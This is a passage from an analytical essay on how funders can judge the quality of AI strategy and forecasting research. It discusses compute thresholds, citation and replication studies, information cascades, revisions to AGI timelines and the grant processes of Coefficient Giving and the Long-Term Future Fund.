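or about a third of the European threshold. A month later DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model built on V3, which in the company's own tests roughly matched OpenAI's o1 at mathematics and coding. Training thresholds also leave out the computing that a model does while answering a question, which has since become an important way to improve its answers.

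A fixed threshold can also cover too many models. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts that between 103 and 306 models will have passed the European threshold by the end of 2028. By then, the threshold may no longer identify the models that most need attention.

In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) defend a more modest use of compute, as a first filter for deciding which models deserve a closer look. They agree that it should not determine the safety measures alone. Compute seems suited to this role because a regulator can estimate it before anyone has tested the model. The exact figures have much weaker support. The research may therefore have been sound about the general approach even if 10²⁶ was little more than a reasonable guess, and a funder would have to assess the two claims separately.

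### Citations of findings that failed to replicate

Citations by other researchers may be an unreliable sign of quality, even though researchers are better placed than officials to notice mistakes. Serra-Garcia and Gneezy (2021), in *Nonreplicable publications are cited more than replicable ones*, examined 80 papers from leading psychology and economics journals and from *Nature* and *Science*, whose experiments had been repeated by three large projects. A replication counted as successful if it found a statistically significant effect in the same direction as the original.

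By the end of 2019, the papers that failed to replicate had on average 153 more citations each than those that replicated, or about 16 more a year. This is a large gap, given that recent papers in *Nature* and *Science* were getting about 38 to 44 citations a year. The gap did not change significantly after the replication projects published the failures. Serra-Garcia and Gneezy also found that only 12 per cent of later citations of the failed findings acknowledged the failure.

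Experts who bet on the results beforehand predicted fairly well which findings would replicate. The papers they doubted also had more citations. Serra-Garcia and Gneezy suggest that journals apply lower standards to interesting results, though they could not test this. The statistician Andrew Gelman discussed the study in a 2024 blog post with the same title. One commenter there offered the simpler explanation that surprising results are more likely to be flukes and also attract more attention, so the pattern could appear even if reviewers treated every paper alike.

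The finding itself was misreported as it spread. The press release turned 153 more citations into "153 times more", and Horizons' *Non-replicable work is gaining more citations* reported that failed papers were cited over 150 times more often. Gelman pointed out that the figure is a difference, not a ratio.

He also agreed with a reader, Carol Ting, that it is a mistake to sort papers into replicable and nonreplicable by whether one repeat passed a significance threshold. The choice of test matters a great deal, as *The Quantification of Replicability* (2026) also stresses. *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026) covered 274 claims from 54 journals. By the usual standard of significance, 55 per cent replicated, but rates ranged from 29 to 75 per cent across thirteen ways of judging success.

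Larger studies have not confirmed that papers that fail to replicate get more citations. Dougherty and Horne (2022), in *Citation counts and journal impact factors do not capture some indicators*, examined 190 replication attempts, of which 80 succeeded. Citations did not predict success, and the data favoured no relationship by about 13 to 1. In some 45,000 other articles, citations were also weak and inconsistent predictors of accurate statistics and strong evidence. In systems biology, the relationship seems to be positive. *Bayesian estimation reveals that reproducible models in Systems Biology get more citations* found that reproducible models published from 2013 to 2020 got about 30 per cent more citations.

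The evidence is also mixed on whether researchers cite a finding less after others identify problems with it. Clark, Connor and Isch (2023), in *Failing to replicate predicts citation declines in psychology*, followed 228 papers before and after a failed replication. They estimate that the failure reduced the average paper's citations by 14 per cent, from about 24 a year to 21. Part of the decline could have other causes, because the papers were not chosen for replication at random. In economics, Ankel-Peters, Fiala and colleagues, in *Is Economics Self-Correcting?*, found that critical comments in the *American Economic Review* did not reduce citations of the original papers, even when the comments identified substantive problems.

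The correlation between citations and reliability is probably close to zero, and its sign may vary between fields. Even if it were 0.05, a funder who chose the most-cited tenth of papers would get work only about 0.09 standard deviations more reliable than average. Citations are probably no better a guide to the soundness of a strategy argument about 2070, because nobody can check such an argument by repeating an experiment.

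### The dispute over funding forecasting

In 2026 a former top-ranked forecaster on Manifold Markets argued that effective altruist funders should stop paying for forecasting. He estimated that they had spent close to $100 million on platforms, research institutes and software, with few tangible gains. He credited other programmes with getting hens out of cages, getting laws passed and saving about 200,000 lives from malaria. He accepted that the early grants might have been reasonable gambles, but thought that funders have to stop when a gamble fails. He thought forecasting continued because it is an enjoyable game that feels productive.

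Josh Rosenberg, chief executive of the Forecasting Research Institute, acknowledged his conflict of interest in his reply. He said the institute had informed AI companies' safety policies and advised senior US national security officials, but that he could not share most of the details. Other effects are diffuse, such as citations in newspapers and major reports for policymakers. Rosenberg thought forecasting research should be compared with think tanks and organisations that publish data for everyone to use, but he had been disappointed by most attempts to measure their impact.

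His most concrete public example concerns the XPT, whose participants predicted that AI systems would soon reach the top scores on most existing benchmarks. Progress on those benchmarks also turned out not to be a crux in disagreements about AI's effects. Rosenberg says these results partly inspired Coefficient Giving to launch a grant programme for better benchmarks. The programme's public announcement cites the tournament, and the funder told the institute that the results had played a role.

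This is good evidence that a funder used the research, but not that the research was decisive, since Rosenberg claims only partial credit. Coefficient Giving has also paid for some of the institute's work, so it is not an independent customer. The example does show that research can be useful without being very accurate. Participants in the same tournament underestimated how fast benchmark scores would rise, but they were right that the benchmarks would soon be too easy.

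One critic answered that saying forecasts informed a policy is not enough, because nobody had shown whether the effect was good or bad. Rosenberg agreed, and said that the institute lets its funders assess confidential case studies and has targets for increasing its prominent citations. Such targets are easy to check, but they give the institute a reason to seek citations for their own sake.

The missing public evidence should lower a reader's confidence in the impact somewhat. Secrecy is a reason to lower it less, but as with Team B's submarine detector, the lack of evidence can't count in favour of the claim.

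People who sell forecasting to organisations offered another explanation for the lack of results. The founder of a company that has run internal prediction markets since 2006 said that clients left because too few employees took part or because managers ignored the results, and that none of its more than 150 clients had left because the forecasts were inaccurate. A former adviser at the British Treasury wrote that a minister's staff would probably return advice containing a bare percentage as too technical. These accounts come from people with services to sell, but they suggest that good work can go unused for reasons unrelated to its quality.

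### When more influence does more harm

Another commenter suspected that the institute's advice had made AI companies' safety policies worse, because superforecasters put the risk of extinction so low. Rosenberg replied that this work had mostly concerned biological and cyber risks, on which superforecasters and specialists largely agree. Neither could show from public evidence whether the policies had improved. The same uncertainty applies to any count of uptake, because advice counts the same whether it made a policy better or worse.

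Suppose that each use of some advice does one unit of good if the advice is right and one unit of harm if it is wrong. If the advice is right with probability *p*, the expected effect of each use is

*p* − (1 − *p*) = 2*p* − 1.

If each use of right advice adds one unit of value and each use of wrong advice subtracts one, a hundred uses of advice that is right 60 per cent of the time have an expected effect of +20, compared with −10 for advice that is right 45 per cent of the time. A funder who only counted uses would give both the same score.

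| Chance that the advice is right | Effect per use if errors do one unit of harm | Effect per use if errors do two units |
|---|---|---|
| 45% | −0.10 | −0.65 |
| 60% | +0.20 | −0.20 |
| 70% | +0.40 | +0.10 |

If wrong advice does *h* times as much harm as right advice does good, the advice has to be right more than *h*/(1 + *h*) of the time to do good on average. If *h* is 2, it has to be right more than two thirds of the time. For some mistakes in AI policy, such as wrongly assuring a government that a system is safe, *h* could be much higher.

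These figures compare following the advice with doing nothing, but officials usually have other advisers. If a report that is right 60 per cent of the time replaces advice that was right 55 per cent of the time, it adds only 0.1 units per use. If it replaces advice that was right 70 per cent of the time, each use does 0.2 units of harm, even though the report is right more often than not.

Many uses of one report do not average out as many independent decisions would. If a hundred agencies adopt the same forecast, either all of them benefit or all of them suffer. If each gains one unit when the forecast is right and loses one when it is wrong, a 60 per cent chance of being right gives an expected total of +20, the same as for independent decisions, but the actual total is either +100 or −100.

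Uptake would be better evidence if officials could tell good advice from bad. Suppose that 45 per cent of the available advice is right, and that officials follow 30 per cent of the right advice and 20 per cent of the wrong advice. Out of a thousand pieces of advice, they would follow 135 right ones and 110 wrong ones, so about 55 per cent of the advice they used would be right. If following right advice does one unit of good and following wrong advice does one unit of harm, uptake would do good on average, even though most of the available advice was wrong. But the two rates could be reversed if wrong advice is more appealing because it is more striking. Only about 35 per cent of the advice they used would then be right, and each use would do about 0.29 units of harm on average.

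A funder could test whether uptake indicates quality by collecting intermediate claims from old briefings, some that officials acted on and some that they ignored, and checking how many of each came true. She would have to leave out predictions that the officials' actions could have kept from coming true. If the claims that officials acted on did no better than the others, she would have little reason to treat uptake as a sign of quality.

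## How poor strategy research persists

Competition drives out bad restaurants because customers can judge a meal after eating it and don't return if it was bad. It works less well on surgeons, because a patient whose surgeon removes her appendix feels the same afterwards whether or not the appendix was diseased. The economists Michael Darby and Edi Karni gave the appendix example in 1973, when they introduced the term "credence goods" for things whose quality buyers can't easily check even after using them. Competition probably works even less well on AI strategists, whose clients may never learn whether the advice was right.

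Darby and Karni were mainly interested in fraud by sellers who know more than their customers, such as a garage that replaces a working part. But a strategist, like her customers, usually doesn't know whether her conclusion is true. She can sell poor work in good faith for her whole career, and an inspector can't catch her by comparing what she wrote with what she knew.

Even honest research teams face commercial pressure. If a careful team takes a year to write a report, a hasty team takes four months, and funders can't tell which report is better, the hasty team can earn three times as much and hire more people. The careful team then has to find a patient funder, work faster or close.

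### Methods that spread because they are productive

Pressure to publish can lower the standards of a whole field without anyone cheating, as Smaldino and McElreath (2016) argue in *The Natural Selection of Bad Science*. Researchers use different methods, and students learn them from their supervisors. If careers depend on publishing, the methods that produce the most papers will spread, whatever researchers intend.

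Smaldino and McElreath's main evidence concerns statistical power, the chance that a study will detect an effect that exists. A much-cited 1962 paper urged psychologists to increase it. Smaldino and McElreath compiled 44 reviews of studies published between 1960 and 2011, and found that average power to detect a small effect was only 0.24, with no sign of improvement. Low-powered studies take few resources, so a researcher can run many of them and publish the ones that seem to work.

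Smaldino and McElreath also simulated 100 laboratories testing hypotheses, of which only a tenth were true. In the basic version, laboratories could publish only positive results. A laboratory with power *W* that puts effort *e* into rigour wrongly confirms a false hypothesis with probability

*W* / (1 + (1 − *W*)*e*).

Effort (*e*) runs from 1 to 100 and also takes time, so a laboratory's chance of starting a study in each period is 1 − 0.2 log₁₀ *e*. The table applies these formulas to laboratories with a power of 0.8.

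| Effort | Papers per 100 periods | True findings | False findings | Share of papers that are false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75 (the starting level) | 7.8 | 5.0 | 2.8 | 36% |
| 10 | 25.6 | 6.4 | 19.2 | 75% |
| 1 | 68.0 | 8.0 | 60.0 | 88% |

In the simulations, an old laboratory closes after each period and a productive one founds a new laboratory with nearly the same methods. Effort fell steadily and false findings multiplied. Replication slowed the decline but did not stop it, although the original laboratory's penalty for a failed replication was a hundred times its reward for a new finding. A funder who remembers only the successes could miss the problem, because the table shows that the least careful laboratory makes more true discoveries than the most careful one.

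In strategy research, a striking conclusion is probably easier to publish than an inconclusive one, and hardly anyone tries to replicate a report. But the field is small enough for funders to know many researchers personally and reward a reputation for care. The simulation shows how standards could fall, though nobody seems to have measured whether strategy reports have become hastier.

### How citations turn a guess into a fact

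Poor work can also gain authority as other people cite it. *How citation distortions create unfounded authority* (Greenberg, 2009) traced the belief that in inclusion body myositis, a muscle disease, patients' muscles produce a protein called beta amyloid that damages them. Greenberg mapped the 242 papers that addressed this claim and the 675 citations among them that supported or disputed it.

Greenberg found three distortions. Authors tended not to cite papers that weakened or refuted the belief. Papers without relevant data amplified the belief by citing other papers. Some authors cited a hypothesis as if it were an established fact. He found the same distortions in grant applications to the US National Institutes of Health, where applicants sometimes used them to justify requests for money.

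The network contained 220,553 chains of citations supporting the belief. The count can get this high because each new layer of papers can multiply the number of chains. If three reviews cite one experiment, five papers each cite all three reviews, and five more each cite all five of those papers, the 43 citations form 75 different chains from the last five papers back to the same single experiment.

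Poor research can persist without dishonesty. In *The psychology of experimental psychologists*, a researcher recalls regularly citing three twin studies that found a strong genetic component in children's language disorders. For a year or two, she left a fourth study that disagreed out of her talks, although she knew it well and had worked with its authors. She noticed the omission only when she wrote a review. Other authors cite an original source that they know only through another paper. *Detecting Invisible Triangular Citations in Biomedical Research Using a Dual-Threshold Framework* links this habit to unreliable chains of information. A reader who sees two papers citing the same source may then think that both authors checked it.

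Something similar happened to the forecast in *AI 2027*. When the scenario appeared in April 2025, Daniel Kokotajlo, its lead author, had a median date of 2028 for AGI, and Lifland had 2031. The single most likely year was 2027, but a median can be much later than the most likely year. *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* criticizes several news outlets for implying that the forecasters had been confident about 2027. Some outlets also compared that year with a newer median, which made the change in the forecasters' views look larger than it was. The forecasters wrote to every outlet's contact address, and the only outlet that replied denied that its article contained any mistake.

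### Deference and copying

Most people can't check most arguments, so it is sensible to give more weight to those who know more. But this can go wrong, because status is easier to see than judgement. Nanda warns about one such mistake, trusting good researchers on strategy. People may also defer to a view without knowing exactly what it is.

In 2020, Ben Garfinkel, one of Carlsmith's reviewers and then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, hosted an online discussion, *AMA or discuss my 80K podcast episode*. One participant remembered people around 2016 and 2017 interpreting at length a few cryptic remarks they had heard third-hand. For a while, people were agitated because "people at OpenAI had short timelines", although it was unclear who had them or how short they were. The participant thought that everyone, himself included, would usually have done better to take an online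 course in machine learning. Garfinkel added that people had often underestimated how uncertain and optimistic prominent members of the community were. So a community can defer to a view that its supposed source doesn't hold.

Sushil Bikhchandani, David Hirshleifer and Ivo Welch showed in 1992 that even rational copying can lead a group to the wrong conclusion. In a version of their model, funders decide one after another whether a research programme is promising. Each has private evidence that is right 60 per cent of the time, and sees the earlier decisions but not the evidence behind them.

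1. The first funder follows her own evidence, so she is right 60 per cent of the time.
2. The second funder agrees with her if his evidence points the same way. If it doesn't, the two pieces of evidence cancel out and he tosses a coin. After a right decision he is therefore right with probability 0.6 + 0.4/2 = 0.8, and after a wrong one he is wrong with probability 0.4 + 0.6/2 = 0.7.
3. Both are right with probability 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48 and both are wrong with probability 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.28. They disagree the rest of the time.
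4. If they agree, the third funder copies them whatever her own evidence. Their agreement favours their choice by 0.48 to 0.28, or 1.71 to 1, while contrary evidence of her own counts for only 1.5 to 1. Her decision reveals nothing new, so everyone after her does the same.
5. If they disagree, their decisions cancel out and the third funder starts again as if she were the first.

The herd therefore settles on the wrong answer with probability 0.28 / (0.48 + 0.28), or about 37 per cent. (This falls to 31 per cent if funders follow their own evidence instead of tossing a coin.)

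| Accuracy of each person's evidence | One person wrong | Herd wrong | Majority of 11 independent people wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 40% | 37% | 25% |
| 70% | 30% | 25% | 8% |
| 80% | 20% | 14% | 1% |

If each funder is right 60 per cent of the time, the herd is barely more accurate than one funder, however many join it. A majority of 101 independent funders would be wrong only about 2 per cent of the time. An observer who mistakes a herd of 101 funders for independent judges may therefore be almost certain that they are right, when she should be only 63 per cent confident.

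The herd's choice is also easy to reverse because it rests on so little evidence. Publishing two new pieces of equally good evidence against it would lower that confidence to 43 per cent. Strategy researchers publish reasons as well as conclusions, so they probably learn from one another better than people do in the model. The model fits grants and career choices better, since outsiders see the decision but rarely the evidence behind it.

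### Almost right, or only early

Even when a prediction is tested and fails, the forecaster can explain the failure away. Tetlock described several such defences in his 2005 book *Expert Political Judgment*. Experts who had expected the Soviet Communist Party to stay in power could point out that the hardliners' coup of August 1991 had nearly succeeded. Those who had expected Quebec to leave Canada could point to the 1995 referendum, which the separatists lost by about one percentage point. Others said they were wrong only about the timing.

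These defences are sometimes true; the referendum, for example, really was close. But experts used them selectively, which is suspicious. Those who had been right seldom said they had almost been wrong. A reader can check whether a forecaster questions her successes as readily as her failures.

A theory should also lose some credibility when its supporters say it was "only early", even though they may be right that AGI will arrive soon. Suppose a reader gives equal credence to two theories, one that gives AGI by 2030 an 80 per cent chance and one that gives it a 20 per cent chance. If 2030 passes without AGI, her credence in the first theory should fall from 50 to 20 per cent.

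However, a forecaster can keep moving her date back in good faith. If she thinks AGI has a 13 per cent chance of arriving each year, her median will always be about five years ahead. She will move it back each year that AGI does not arrive, without making excuses. But by her estimate, there is only a 25 per cent chance of ten years passing without AGI, so if that happens, readers should doubt the estimate more, even though she has been consistent.

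### Why few people wrote refutations

Showing that an argument is wrong takes work and usually brings little reward. In *How sure are we about this AI stuff?*, a talk at an effective altruism conference, Garfinkel (2018) said that the case for existential accidents with AI, meaning safety failures severe enough to derail civilisation, had received very little detailed written criticism. The published case consisted mostly of Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* and essays by Yudkowsky. Many AI researchers dismissed it, but few explained point by point where it went wrong. People outside the field might keep their doubts to themselves for fear of sounding ignorant.

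A generally favourable reply, *Thoughts on Ben Garfinkel's "How sure are we about this AI stuff?"*, put it more bluntly: "We have no good critics." Its author thought sceptics such as Andrew Ng and Yann LeCun found the arguments so obviously misguided that a full response seemed a waste of time. If so, qualified people are least likely to refute the arguments they think are worst.

The lack of a refutation is weak evidence that an argument is sound. If 20 per cent of flawed arguments attract a detailed refutation and 5 per cent of sound arguments attract a mistaken refutation, a reader who starts out 50 per cent confident that an argument is sound should be only 54 per cent confident after finding no refutation.

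#### What Garfinkel thought was missing

Garfinkel objected to the typical disaster story, in which one AI system suddenly becomes far more capable than everything else and then pursues a simple goal that its designers specified badly. He saw no clear reason to expect such a jump. The story also assumes that developers build a capable system and then give it a goal, whereas in machine learning they usually give a system feedback while it becomes more capable. And he pointed out that systems had already learned behaviour too subtle for anyone to specify exactly, such as recognising faces.

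He cautioned that he was not a technical researcher and that better arguments might exist unpublished. He still thought AI safety and governance were more promising than most areas, partly because fewer than about a hundred people worked on them with the very long term in mind. But he objected that people were making large career decisions based on a case that nobody had properly worked out. In *Nick Beckstead Fireside Chat (2018)*, the interviewer Rob Wiblin similarly observed that interest in existential risk had grown since 2012 without many new arguments.

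By 2020 Garfinkel no longer found the central argument of *Superintelligence* very compelling. He believed many others had also become more sceptical, and he felt something had gone wrong, because some of the arguments that changed their minds were more than a decade old. Other participants in the discussion disputed parts of this account. One pointed out that readers of the forum LessWrong had noticed flaws in the classic arguments, and Garfinkel agreed that Robin Hanson and Katja Grace had published good critiques long before. Another thought that few individuals had changed their minds and that newcomers with different views had shifted the average view. He had shared an office for months with people whose views he considered badly mistaken, without ever discussing those views.

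Both accounts suggest that criticism spread slowly, but they rely on memory, as does a third participant's account, which matches Garfinkel's. None of the three shows that the early arguments led to bad decisions. Garfinkel thought the money and attention given to AI might have been about right, since the area had been so neglected.

### A study of predictions and its own error

Predictions of when human-level AI will arrive provide a longer record. Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI*, used a database of predictions going back to 1950, 95 of which they could reduce to a single year. The dates were often fifty years apart. About a third of the predictions placed AI between 16 and 25 years ahead, close enough to make the predictor's work seem relevant but too distant for her to be proved wrong soon. They found no support for another popular theory, that people predict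 AI will arrive just in time to save their own lives. Only 12 of 55 predictions fell within five years of the predictor's expected death.

Armstrong and Sotala also mistakenly concluded that experts' predictions were indistinguishable from those of non-experts. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, noticed that the public spreadsheet had no column for whether a person was an expert. Armstrong and Sotala had apparently misread a column that recorded whether the prediction relied on expert authority rather than, say, a model. As a result, Ray Kurzweil and four others were counted as both experts and non-experts. Grace and her colleagues had separately sorted the predictors into four groups by field, and Armstrong calculated how far in the future each group expected AI.

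| Group | Predicted AI in 10–25 years | Predicted AI in more than 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers working on AGI | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Everyone else | 13% | 50% |

AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* describes a cleaned version of the data, which removes duplicates and other unsuitable entries and adds some missing predictions, leaving 65. The groups no longer look alike in this version, though they are small. Among predictions made since 2000, the median date was 2033 for AGI researchers and 2051 for other AI researchers. AGI researchers may have chosen their field because they already expected AGI soon, so the gap is not evidence that either group is right.

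The cleaned data also provides some evidence that people with striking views are more likely to publish them. People who volunteered predictions in public gave dates roughly a decade earlier than similar people who answered surveys. However, AI Impacts warns that the comparison is rough, and about half of the surveys agreed well with the public statements.

The correction is partly encouraging. Sotala (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, accepted the mistake and said that Grace had found it because the data was public. But the correction took four years. Grace thought redoing the analysis with real experts would be straightforward and delayed her post hoping to do it, but she didn't have time. AI Impacts has not re-tested the original findings on the cleaned data either. Grace corrected a false claim, but the question of whether experts predict AI better than other people stayed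 open because nobody had a strong enough reason to finish the analysis.

### Arguments that people did revise

Some bad arguments do lose support. Garfinkel thought a 2018 post by the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, arguing against a sudden jump in AI capabilities, had shifted many people's views. Critics have also gained influence. Garfinkel later became director of the Centre for the Governance of AI, and Open Philanthropy paid for reviews from people who disagreed with Carlsmith in both directions. Detailed criticism is also more common than it was in 2018. When *AI 2027* appeared, titotal checked its code, and the well-known sceptic Gary Marcus responded at length in *The "AI 2027" Scenario*. Marcus called *AI 2027* masterful at making a danger vivid but objected that it contained no serious analysis of alternatives.

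The scenario's forecasters have meanwhile published a history of their median dates for AGI.

| When they made the forecast | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| July 2022 (Lifland), December 2022 (Kokotajlo) | 2027 | 2050 |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |

Forecasters who wanted to hide their mistakes would be unlikely to publish such a list. Lifland moved his date from 2031 to 2033 in July 2025, partly because of corrections to the timelines model. He also admits that he probably made an earlier change, from 2038 to 2035, at least partly because he spent time with people who expected AGI sooner. He may have learned from them or just copied them, and he can't fully tell which from memory.

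One reader said it would be more useful to know which facts or framings the forecasters have changed their minds about. This is a good request, because readers can't tell from a revised date alone whether a forecaster had a good reason to revise it.

### Telling poor work from a reasonable minority view

A sound but unpopular argument can look much like a bad one to outsiders. In both cases, a few supporters cite one another, most experts ignore the argument, and no outcome shows whether it is right. In 2021 Lifland's median forecast for AGI was 2060, partly because he assumed that people in AI safety were biased towards short timelines or selected for them. A year later he wrote that he had badly underestimated progress on two benchmarks. The bias may have been real, but it wasn't evidence of how fast AI was improving.

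The usual warning signs help little because they are almost as common among reasonable unpopular views as among poor ones. As an invented example, suppose that 10 of 100 persistent unpopular views are reasonable and 90 are poor, and that 80 per cent of the reasonable views and 90 per cent of the poor ones depend on a small group of people who cite one another. A view with this feature has a 9 per cent chance of being reasonable, compared with 10 per cent for a view chosen at random. A sign that is much less common among poor views than among reasonable ones would be much more useful. If 70 per cent of the reasonable views but only 20 per cent of the poor ones have supporters who publicly dropped a refuted argument, a view with such supporters has a 28 per cent chance of being reasonable.

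Garfinkel suggested watching for "justification drift", where a community's interest in AI stays constant while its reasons change. Someone who gives up an argument should become less confident in its conclusion. If she was 60 per cent confident and the argument had tripled the odds, her confidence should fall to 33 per cent. She can return to 60 per cent if she finds an equally strong replacement, but a replacement found just when she needs it deserves extra scrutiny. Garfinkel treats drift as a prompt for self-criticism rather than proof of motivated reasoning. That seems right, because people's reasons for working on AI should change as AI changes.

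Sometimes even a careful reader can't tell who is right. One participant in Garfinkel's discussion thought that when a disagreement can't be resolved, it might be best for different groups to bet on different views, as in long-running disputes between schools of economics or theories of quantum gravity. This is reasonable for research, where a mistaken programme mostly wastes money and time. It works less well for a law or a treaty, because a government can't adopt two opposite policies and wait to see which group was right.

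## How funders assess strategy research in practice

Two funders of strategy research, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) and the Long-Term Future Fund, have described how they choose and review grants. Both rely mainly on their staff's judgement of people and plans, and have published enough figures for outsiders to check parts of that judgement.

### How a grant gets approved

Coefficient Giving lists strategic analysis and threat modelling among the AI governance work it wants to support. According to its *Grantmaking Process*, a grant investigator on staff usually finds a possible grantee and writes a short note for senior colleagues. If they are interested, the investigator typically spends one to three months looking into the grant, which takes about 20 hours of the grantee's time. The investigator then writes a longer case for the grant, and managers and senior leaders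 usually decide within two weeks. An outside funding partner must also approve the grant, but more than 99.5 per cent of grants that reach this stage receive funding. The internal decision is therefore almost always final, and much of what the approvers know about the research probably comes from a single investigator's write-up.

Coefficient Giving doesn't require written reports by default. For most grants, the investigator asks for an update every six months or so, and a renewal involves a new investigation focused on progress. According to guidance from at least one of its funds, Coefficient Giving often gives a grantee another year of funding when it decides not to renew, so stopping a programme can be slow even after the funder has lost faith in it.

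The Long-Term Future Fund made smaller grants, often to individuals. Between March 2022 and March 2023, it received 878 applications and funded 263, at an average of about $34,600. A manager investigated each application and scored it from −5 to +5, and other managers could add their own scores. The fund approved an application if its average score passed a threshold, which rose from between 2.0 and 2.5 to 2.9 in 2023, when money was short. Managers scored carefully only near the threshold, because they mainly wanted to know whether an application would pass. This saved time but made the scores less useful for testing later whether the highest-rated grants did best.

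Managers at the Long-Term Future Fund gave a lot of weight to the applicant as well as the proposal. Linch Zhang, one of the managers, described a typical borderline applicant as a recent graduate of a leading university whose mentor is excited about a project that the managers find unconvincing. A stronger track record or signs of exceptional talent would help, and signs of deceit would count against the applicant. In 2020, the fund recruited two managers for their backgrounds in AI safety and strategy research.

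Asya Bergal, who chaired the Long-Term Future Fund, recounts in *Reflections on my time on the Long-Term Future Fund* (2023) that its managers generally worked three to ten hours a week alongside other jobs. By default, only one manager looked at most applications, and Bergal gave a second opinion. Studies of peer review suggest that a single reviewer's score is mostly noise, so another manager might have reversed many of the close decisions. Bergal also stopped requiring detailed public reports on grants and let some grants stay private so that the fund could make more good ones, a choice she still thinks was right. A former manager who replied to her was sceptical of a system that moved money mainly within existing social circles with little supervision.

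By August 2026 the managers had decided to close the fund. *Closing the LTFF* explains that the fund's track record mostly reflects particular people's judgement, so a new team should not inherit its name. Most of the remaining money will go through Lightcone Commons, which uses the S-Process. In this method, evaluators rank projects, and each funder chooses which evaluators to follow and how much weight to give each. This makes it clear whose judgement a funder is relying on.

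### What the forecasts about grants measure

Open Philanthropy first experimented with numerical forecasts about grants in early 2016, according to its *Internal Forecasts*. Investigators can add predictions to a write-up, each with a probability and a deadline, and they normally mark them true or false later. A sample form in *How accurate are Open Phil's predictions?* (Prieto, 2022) gives an 80 per cent chance that the Global Priorities Institute, a research centre at Oxford, will hire at least two postdoctoral researchers by July 2022.

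*How Accurate Are Our Predictions?* (Prieto, 2022) gives the fullest published results. By March 2022 staff had made 2,850 predictions, of which 1,345 were due and 743 had been scored as true or false. Their average Brier score was 0.217. About half of the predictions came true, and someone who said 50 per cent every time would have scored 0.25.

A Brier score can be split into three parts:

Brier score = calibration error − resolution + *p*(1 − *p*).

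Calibration error is the average squared gap between the stated probabilities and how often the events happened. Resolution measures how well the forecaster separated likely events from unlikely ones, and *p* is the share of all the events that happened. Prieto gives a resolution of 0.037, which leaves a calibration error of about 0.217 + 0.037 − 0.25 = 0.004, or a typical gap of about six percentage points. The staff were well calibrated but did not separate likely events from unlikely ones very well. Their resolution matches that of a perfectly calibrated forecaster who only ever says 31 or 69 per cent. One likely reason it wasn't higher is that the staff made most of the forecasts in seconds or minutes.

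Staff were well calibrated except at the top of the scale, where events they considered more than 90 per cent likely happened only slightly more than half the time. There were eight of these, so presumably five came true. If each had had an independent 95 per cent chance, five or fewer would have come true less than 1 per cent of the time, so the overconfidence is probably real despite the small number. Investigators have some reason to sound certain when they want colleagues to approve a grant, which may have contributed.

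Long-range forecasts were about as accurate as short-range ones, but this is weak evidence about how well anyone can forecast 2070. Only 13 per cent of the predictions looked four or more years ahead, and investigators may have avoided long-range questions that seemed too hard. Investigators also scored their own predictions, and 45 per cent of those that were due had not been scored, often because staff were waiting for the next renewal.

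The larger limitation is that most of Prieto's example forecasts concern hiring, milestones or whether the funder will want to renew the grant. They test whether an investigator knows what a grantee will do, but a research group can hire on schedule and publish on time while being wrong about AI. One example is closer to a forecast of quality, giving a 75 per cent chance that a trusted expert will consider the grantee's work "very good" after two years. Forecasts like this would be more useful for strategy grants, especially if the funder named the expert in advance and the expert didn't know the investigator's forecast.

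GiveWell, which mostly funds global health programmes, has much better feedback but similar problems. Its *Making Predictions about Our Grants* (2024) covers 198 resolved forecasts out of 660 made between 2021 and 2023. Events that staff considered unlikely happened slightly more often than they predicted, and events they considered likely happened slightly less often. For example, forecasts between 10 and 20 per cent averaged 17 per cent, but 25 per cent of those events happened.

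GiveWell could not score some of its forecasts on time because its own work was late. In January 2022, for example, it gave a 60 per cent chance that its estimate of a water programme's cost-effectiveness would reach a certain level by April 2023, but by then it had too little new data to update the estimate. A strategy funder who plans to reassess a report in three years should expect the same problem and budget time for the reassessment when making the grant.

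### A retrospective on 23 grants

A funder can also review old grants to see what came of them. Sempere (2021), in *2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees*, did this as an outsider for two rounds of the Long-Term Future Fund, at least two years after the grants. He searched the web and two discussion forums for each grantee and compared what he found with the grant's apparent goal. He left out five grants because of possible conflicts of interest.

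| Outcome | Grants | Money |
|---|---|---|
| More successful than expected | 6 | $178,500 |
| As successful as expected | 5 | $147,250 |
| Less successful than hoped | 3 | $80,000 |
| Not successful | 3 | $110,000 |
| Very little information | 6 | $287,900 |
| Total | 23 | $803,650 |

Sempere describes this as a success rate of 30 to 40 per cent, but 11 of the 23 grants, or 48 per cent, did at least as well as expected. If all six grants with unknown outcomes succeeded, the rate would be 74 per cent. These six received more than a third of the money, so the missing information matters more than any of the judgements. Sempere followed up on some of the grants with no visible results and found that a few had produced work that was unpublished or hard to find.

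Even the clear successes were judged by proxies. Sempere rated a grant for videos about AI alignment as more successful than expected because average views had risen from about 20,000 to 107,000. He notes that what really matters is whether the videos produced researchers, donors or wider changes in society, which nobody had measured. He also found that grantees who already had experience of the work they proposed did significantly better, which gives some support to the fund's emphasis on track records. But he judged the grants by himself and knew who the grantees were, so it may also have been easier for established people to look successful.

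The evaluator kept his full assessments private, apart from two examples, because a mistaken public verdict could harm someone who had taken a reasonable risk. This is fair to the grantees, but it prevents other people from checking his ratings. A funder could solve most of the problem by having two people rate each grant separately and publishing only the totals and how often the raters agreed.

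### Comparing research in pairs

Assessors need a common scale to compare the value of research. Sempere (2022) tried to build one from people's intuitions in *Valuing research works by eliciting comparisons from EA researchers*. Six researchers each spent one to two hours comparing 15 works, which ranged from a forum comment to Claude Shannon's founding paper on information theory. Using an app that showed two works at a time, they estimated how many times as valuable one was as the other. The unit of value was Manheim and Garrabrant's paper on Goodhart's law.

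The app could then work out a value through several chains of comparisons. Suppose one chain puts a work at 60 times the value of the reference paper, another at 20 times, and a direct comparison at 25 times. Sempere combined such estimates by taking their geometric mean, which in this example is (60 × 20 × 25)^(1/3), or about 31.

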